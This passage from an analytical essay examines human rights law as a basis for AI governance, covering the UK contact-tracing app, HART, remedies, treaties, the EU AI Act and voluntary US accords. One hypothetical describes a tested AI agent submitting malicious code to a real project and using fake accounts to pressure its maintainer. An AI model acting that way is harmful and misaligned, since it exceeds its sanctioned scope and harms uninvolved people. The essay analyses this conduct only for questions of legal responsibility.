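On 1 May, McGregor and seven colleagues sent a parliamentary committee their *Written evidence from Professor Lorna McGregor et al*. They did not oppose the app. The state has a duty to protect life and health, and they thought an app might help. Before the launch, though, they wanted:

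- a dedicated law stating when the app could operate, for how long, and who could see the data;
- published scientific evidence that it would work and that nothing less intrusive would do;
- a full equality and human rights impact assessment, because a data protection assessment would not cover everything, including the exclusion of people without smartphones;
- independent oversight similar to that for other state surveillance.

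NHSX already had an ethics advisory board. McGregor and her colleagues argued that such boards tend to be involved at the start, when a project needs authorisation, whereas an oversight body also monitors the system in use and reviews it afterwards. This continuing oversight is part of what she thinks law adds to ethics.

The government defended itself partly by citing the speed of the work. In the UK Parliament's *The Government's response to Covid-19*, a transcript of oral evidence, a witness promised to publish the app's code and privacy assessment but admitted that the team was working "at enormous speed" and had not released things as early as it would have liked. Harriet Harman, who chaired the committee, proposed a bill to create a human rights commissioner for digital contact tracing. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, thought primary legislation unnecessary, according to Computer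 Weekly's *Draft Covid-19 contact tracing legislation proposes formal oversight*, and the government did not legislate.

The committee's proposals matched much of what the Essex group had asked for, and its report cited the group's evidence. The University of Essex's *Operationalising Human Rights Standards in the Governance of State and Business Use*, which was written to demonstrate the research's impact, presents this as an example of it. But the committee might have reached the same conclusions without the submission.

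The demand for scientific evidence is the hardest to meet. Under European case law, a state must "convincingly" establish its reasons for limiting a right, but nobody could know how well a new app would work before people used it. In Singapore, uptake was reportedly only 17 per cent of the population. Oxford researchers thought that 60 per cent would work best in Britain but that a lower rate could still reduce infections. People could also have died while a government waited for certainty, and the right to life counts in the same legal test. The submission's answer was to keep the app under review and withdraw it if necessary. In her 2022 article, McGregor adds the idea of a sunset clause, under which the legal basis expires unless the government justifies renewing it. That seems a better response to uncertainty than demanding proof in advance.

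Speed turned out to be a weak reason for not legislating. The committee had said a law was feasible before the app's planned launch in mid-May. The government abandoned the app in June and launched a different one in September.

Looking back, McGregor thinks that data protection law narrowed officials' attention, because those who had dealt with privacy tended to assume they had dealt with human rights. She quotes an assessment in which officials saw no need to ask the public's views, partly because the work had to happen very quickly. That assessment covered the NHS Covid-19 Data Store, a separate database, so it is only indirect evidence about the app. She also notes that tracing contacts by app is "qualitatively different" from having a person do it by interview, since an app could record the associations of almost a whole population. This limits the comparison with human conduct in the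 Stanford case, because some things that a person may lawfully do need fresh justification when software does them to everyone.

McGregor is wary of treating legislation as a cure-all, because lawmakers may adopt more permissive rules. At a minimum, she would have public bodies publish the problem they want to solve, the alternatives they considered and the companies involved before a system goes live.

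### Systems whose effects nobody can predict

McGregor, Murray and Ng reject some writers' argument that people should bear less responsibility for algorithms as the algorithms become harder to predict. In their view, an organisation that deploys a system knowing it can't foresee the effects has still chosen to deploy it. They say this choice "might actually result in heightened responsibility", and that the organisation must at least set clear limits on what the system can do and have safeguards ready for when it behaves unexpectedly.

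Human rights law often ties responsibility to foresight. In a judgment against Turkey that McGregor cited in 2022, the European Court of Human Rights considered whether the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to life. An organisation could therefore deny responsibility by saying that it neither knew nor could have known what its system would do. The best reply is that it knew the system was unpredictable, and that this was itself a risk to guard against. But this reply works only if someone could have foreseen roughly what kind of harm might follow.

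A hypothetical case can test the rule, although neither the case nor the application is McGregor's. Suppose a government institute tests how well an AI agent can hack, with internet access on and the agent's safeguards off. The agent submits malicious code to a real software project and creates fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejects the code, and no harm results.

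The institute could hardly argue that the agent's behaviour was unpredictable, since the purpose of testing such agents is to find out what they do. Under the 2019 rule, it should have asked beforehand what a capable hacking agent might do to outsiders, and limited what the agent could reach. Testing it on a sealed copy of the internet would have been safer, but perhaps less informative. A court would have to weigh the value of a realistic test against the risk to people who had not agreed to take part.

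It is less obvious that anyone's human rights were at stake. The maintainer's right to private life is the best candidate, because European case law extends it to sufficiently serious harassment. If the malicious code had spread, it could have exposed the project users' private data or damaged their property. On these facts, a violation looks unlikely. Heightened responsibility does not create a violation where no right was affected, so here the rule matters mostly as a duty to take precautions.

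The 2019 article also mentions a hope that engineers might build human rights into a system so that it complies with them and alerts its supervisor to problems. In the hypothetical case, the institute could not know before the test whether such a safeguard would work, so it would need limits outside the agent as well.

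## Whether human rights law binds the governments and companies that use AI

A ban on deciding by algorithm alone affects only organisations with a duty to obey it, and a police force and a software company have different duties. If British police violate a suspect's right to liberty, the United Kingdom has broken the European Convention on Human Rights. The suspect can go to a British court and, if that fails, to the European Court of Human Rights. If a private company causes the harm, the suspect has no claim against it under international law and can sue only if national law allows.

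### States and companies

McGregor, Murray and Ng apply human rights law to companies mainly through the state's duty of due diligence, which a government can meet by passing laws, inspecting companies and punishing violations. Because the duty is only to try, a government that passes and enforces a sensible law has met it even if a lender breaks that law. Governments also have considerable discretion over how strict to be.

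A government's human rights obligations also depend on which treaties it has joined. Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. The United States ratified the treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, but declared that people can't rely on it directly in American courts. It has never ratified the treaty on economic, social and cultural rights, so it has no general treaty duty on the right to health. China ratified that treaty in 2001 but has never ratified the civil and political one, so it has no general treaty duty on free expression.

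The UN Guiding Principles are the international human rights standard for companies everywhere, including the firms that build most AI. Under them, a company should look for the harm it may do to people's rights, prevent it where possible, and help to remedy the harm it causes. But the principles are not binding, so nobody can sue a company for ignoring them.

McGregor, Murray and Ng acknowledge that human rights law sets only "expectations" for businesses and doesn't currently place direct obligations on them. This is awkward for an argument that relies on the contrast between law and voluntary principles. They add that global companies work across many jurisdictions, which leaves gaps in enforcement, and that it remains hard to get a remedy from such companies. They reply that states still have to deal with harm by third parties, and that the law on business and human rights is developing.

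The point about states is correct, but it means that the binding force comes from national legislatures. Where a legislature has not acted, the UN Guiding Principles are little more enforceable against a company than its own code. The point about legal development is partly a prediction, but it has some support. In 2017 France passed a law that requires its largest companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing serious human rights abuses, which turned part of the UN's expectation into a legal duty.

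Even where no such law exists, the UN Guiding Principles also have one advantage over a company code, because a company like Google can't rewrite them as it can its own AI principles.

### Koniakou's proposal

Koniakou (2022), in *From the “rush to ethics” to the “race for governance”*, proposes to close the gap by extending human rights obligations directly to private actors. She agrees that human rights are a stronger basis for governing AI than ethical principles, and thinks this is a reason to go further than present law does.

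The idea has precedents in national law. South Africa's constitution, for example, binds private persons and companies to its bill of rights where the nature of the right makes that suitable. Under a similar rule, a job applicant rejected by a hiring algorithm could rely on the right to equality against the employer, even without a statute on hiring algorithms.

It is less clear how this would work internationally. No global court hears claims against companies, so a new obligation might add little for the applicant unless states also created a forum to enforce it. Some duties also don't transfer well from states to companies. A state can fulfil the right to education by raising taxes and building schools, but a software firm wouldn't be expected to do either. Someone would therefore have to write a narrower list of duties for companies. Lottie Lane's *Clarifying human rights standards through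 artificial intelligence initiatives* identifies the responsibilities of private AI developers as an area where the law especially needs clarifying. Binding companies to duties that lawyers can't yet describe precisely would be unfair to the companies and would do little to help anyone else.

### HART and the division of responsibility

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) is a good test of how duties divide between a system's makers and its users. Statisticians at the University of Cambridge developed it with Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England. It estimated how likely a suspect was to reoffend, and the police used the result to help decide who could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that postcode carried significant weight in the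 model (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025).

Under the scheme in the 2019 article, the statisticians should have asked whether postcode would act as a proxy for poverty or ethnicity, and the police should also have checked this themselves. If Durham police had later used HART for bail decisions, they would have needed a new human rights impact assessment and been responsible for any harm from the new use. A London police force that bought the tool would have had to check whether a model built on Durham's records worked in London.

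This is sensible, but HART was a joint project, and some of its most important features don't belong clearly to either side. Oswald and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, explain that the developers deliberately made the tool more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it. This statistical setting is also a policy about how many harmless people should lose a place on the programme to keep one dangerous person out, so the police could not reasonably treat it as a technical matter for Cambridge.

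McGregor, Murray and Ng also go too far in clearing a careful buyer of all responsibility for a faulty design. That may be fair between two companies, but a police force is part of the state, and the state is responsible for what its police do to a suspect, whoever wrote the software. The Court of Appeal in England reasoned similarly in 2020, in Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data because it considered the data commercially confidential. The court held that the police had still breached their equality duty, because they had not done what they reasonably could to satisfy themselves that the software was free of racial or sex bias.

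So a public buyer has a reason to refuse software that it can't inspect, but it may not have the bargaining power to insist. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. Unless legislation prevents it, a contract can therefore undo the division of responsibility that McGregor and her co-authors describe.

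### What a remedy would take

Suppose HART rates a man as high risk partly because of his postcode. The police prosecute him, and a court convicts him. Another man with the same record, who lives two miles away, goes on the rehabilitation programme. The police later discover the problem and remove postcode from the model.

This protects future suspects, but the man's conviction still stands. An effective remedy would require someone to reconsider his case, with the power to set the conviction aside or award compensation if the facts justified it. The police would also have to look for other people the model had affected in the same way, and whoever was responsible would have to be held accountable. McGregor, Murray and Ng accept that companies and public bodies may run their own complaints procedures, but note a debate about whether people should have to use one that isn't independent of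 the organisation they are complaining about. They therefore want states to provide ombudsmen and courts as well.

The man also has to find out that an algorithm was involved. Carlo's evidence to the committee included the case of Sarah Meredith, a young woman who needed a liver transplant. A score helped determine who would be offered a liver. Meredith learned through her family's research that her age counted so heavily against her that she would not have been offered one whatever her other data showed. Patients in her position could make little use of a right to a remedy because, according to Carlo, they did not receive full information about the score and had no way to appeal.

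The number of people affected is a further difficulty. Carlo also said that an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefit reviews. Courts could not hear 200,000 separate claims. McGregor and her co-authors briefly suggest that algorithms could themselves be used to provide remedies. That looks practical here, because the records of whom the system flagged could also show who is owed an apology or money.

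### Whether codes and treaties change behaviour

Premise 5 assumes that binding rules do something that voluntary principles don't. There is evidence on both, and it isn't very encouraging about either.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios that raised ethical problems. They told some participants to consider the code and compared their answers with those of a control group. The code had no observed effect.

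The experiment fairly tests whether reminding people about a code of ethics changes their decisions. It is a weaker test of company AI principles, which might work in other ways, such as by giving a review board the authority to stop a product. Developers may also act differently at work, where a manager is waiting for them to ship software, than they say they would in a scenario.

The best-known sceptical study of treaties is Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002). She compared the records of 166 countries over nearly 40 years in five areas, including torture and fair trials. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that hadn't. But after she allowed for other influences, such as wealth and war, countries that had ratified often had worse records than she would have expected. One explanation is that a government can win approval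 abroad by ratifying a treaty and then feel less pressure to comply.

Hathaway could not assign treaties to countries at random, so governments that ratified may have differed from the others in ways she didn't measure. Christopher Fariss, a political scientist, later pointed out that human rights monitors have become stricter over the decades, which makes recent conduct look worse than similar conduct in the past. When he corrected for this, ratification was associated with better treatment of people. The disagreement is partly about measurement, and there is little data beyond the 166 countries already studied.

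These studies can't be compared directly because one measured what individuals said after an experimenter showed them a code, and the other measured what governments did over decades. But Hathaway's result makes it hard to argue that a standard changes conduct simply because it is legally binding. If treaties work, they probably work through the courts, campaigners and officials who use them.

Votes for prisoners in Britain show how slow that can be. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the blanket ban in 2005. McGregor points out that, while the government resisted, a joint committee of both houses of Parliament drafted a bill to comply. The bill never became law. The Council of Europe closed the case in 2018, after 13 years of argument, when the government agreed to a very small change that let some prisoners vote while on temporary release. Still, the ruling gave people inside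 the state grounds to challenge the government's position and meant the government had to keep explaining itself, which a company that breaks its own principles doesn't usually have to do.

McGregor answers doubts about the effectiveness of human rights law by arguing that rights need to become part of the ordinary work of ministries, local councils and businesses, with courts as one method among several. This is plausible, but it weakens the contrast with voluntary principles, because a well-run company could build its own principles into its ordinary work too.

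### Treaties and legislation in late 2026

Since 2019 governments have produced several laws and drafts that could fill the gaps McGregor and her co-authors identified. Progress has been uneven.

The treaty closest to their position is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which also covers democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026), which drew it up, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It opened for signature in September 2024. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and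 the EU isn't a member state. The treaty was therefore not in force and bound nobody.

Even in force, the convention would let each state choose whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors such as companies, or to take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. Norway has chosen to apply them, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply them to companies through its AI Act, so the duties of a company in France or Poland would come from the Act.

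One of those duties, in Article 27 of the AI Act, resembles the human rights impact assessment that McGregor recommends. Certain organisations must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score people's credit or price their life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints. The bank with the postcode model would have to do all this. But the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, not on its developer, and it doesn't cover many uses of AI.

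The Act originally set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which could move the date for credit scoring to December 2027. Legislators can therefore weaken or delay binding rules too, but they have to do it in public, through votes in the European Parliament and among the member states, whereas a company can change its principles on its own.

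A UN treaty on business and human rights is further away. The Human Rights Council set up a working group to negotiate one in 2014, and by October 2025 the group had held 11 sessions without agreeing on a text. Recent drafts would oblige states to regulate companies and improve access to remedies, but would not bind companies directly. A treaty based on them would therefore do less than Koniakou proposes.

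In Britain, the same committee that took McGregor's evidence on the contact-tracing app began an inquiry into AI in July 2025. Its specialist adviser was Karen Yeung, the critic of "ethics washing". The committee published its report on 14 September 2026. It concluded that British law on AI is "patchy and confused" and mostly applies when someone uses a system, which leaves designers with too little responsibility. It recommended:

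- a dedicated AI Bill that would also give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention;
- due diligence duties for everyone who designs, develops or deploys high-risk systems, graded by their role and the seriousness of the risk;
- approval before anyone can supply or deploy a system with a high risk of harming human rights;
- an independent regulator with powers to set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing.

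The committee also wants to prohibit AI that infers people's emotions and the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread harm and could evade human control, Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. This goes well beyond the 2019 article, whose prohibitions concern particular uses.

The report supports McGregor's starting point but complicates premise 4. Human rights law already applied to the British state throughout the period the committee examined, yet the committee found that people could suffer harm from AI and get no redress. It took its standards from existing rights but thought a new statute and a new regulator were necessary to make them work. McGregor and Rau had allowed for legislation of this kind, but the report gives little support to reading "no need to reinvent the wheel" as a reason not to legislate.

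The government has not taken up the proposals. It had two months to reply to the report, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed with no commitments. In July 2024 the government had promised to seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but no bill had appeared by the time of the report.

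### Promises with auditors

While these laws were pending, the American government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

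Companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House before. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (White House, 2024) reports that Apple became the sixteenth company to join an earlier set in July 2024. Those commitments already included testing by outside experts. But an auditor with regular access to a company could improve on a bare statement of values. Much of the criticism of ethical principles is that nobody can tell whether a company follows them. A competent auditor could tell, and might find problems that a court would never hear about because the people affected don't know an algorithm was involved. For now, the accord may also do more to check what OpenAI does than a convention with one ratification.

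How much more depends on details that the deadlines leave open. If the companies hire auditors in December and the minimum standards arrive in January, the auditors will start work without knowing exactly what to check against. A company that pays its auditor may choose a lenient one. An audit is most useful to outsiders if they can read the results. The administration has a poor record on openness with a separate scheme, the voluntary framework for government review of frontier AI under an executive order of June 2026. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework itself.

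British practice has a similar weakness. Developers choose whether to give the government's AI Security Institute access for testing, and the institute has no statutory power, as the committee noted in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Regulators can't stop a release that the testers think is dangerous.

Voluntary principles can sometimes have legal consequences under American consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, including by breaking public promises. In 2012 Facebook settled the commission's charges that it had misled users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. An AI company that advertised its audited safeguards and then ignored them might face a similar case.

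But the offence would be deception, which a company can avoid by promising less. The bank could drop its claim to be fair, pass every audit of its remaining promises, and go on rejecting people because of their postcodes. A rejected applicant would need a law against discrimination and a court or regulator willing to apply it to the bank.
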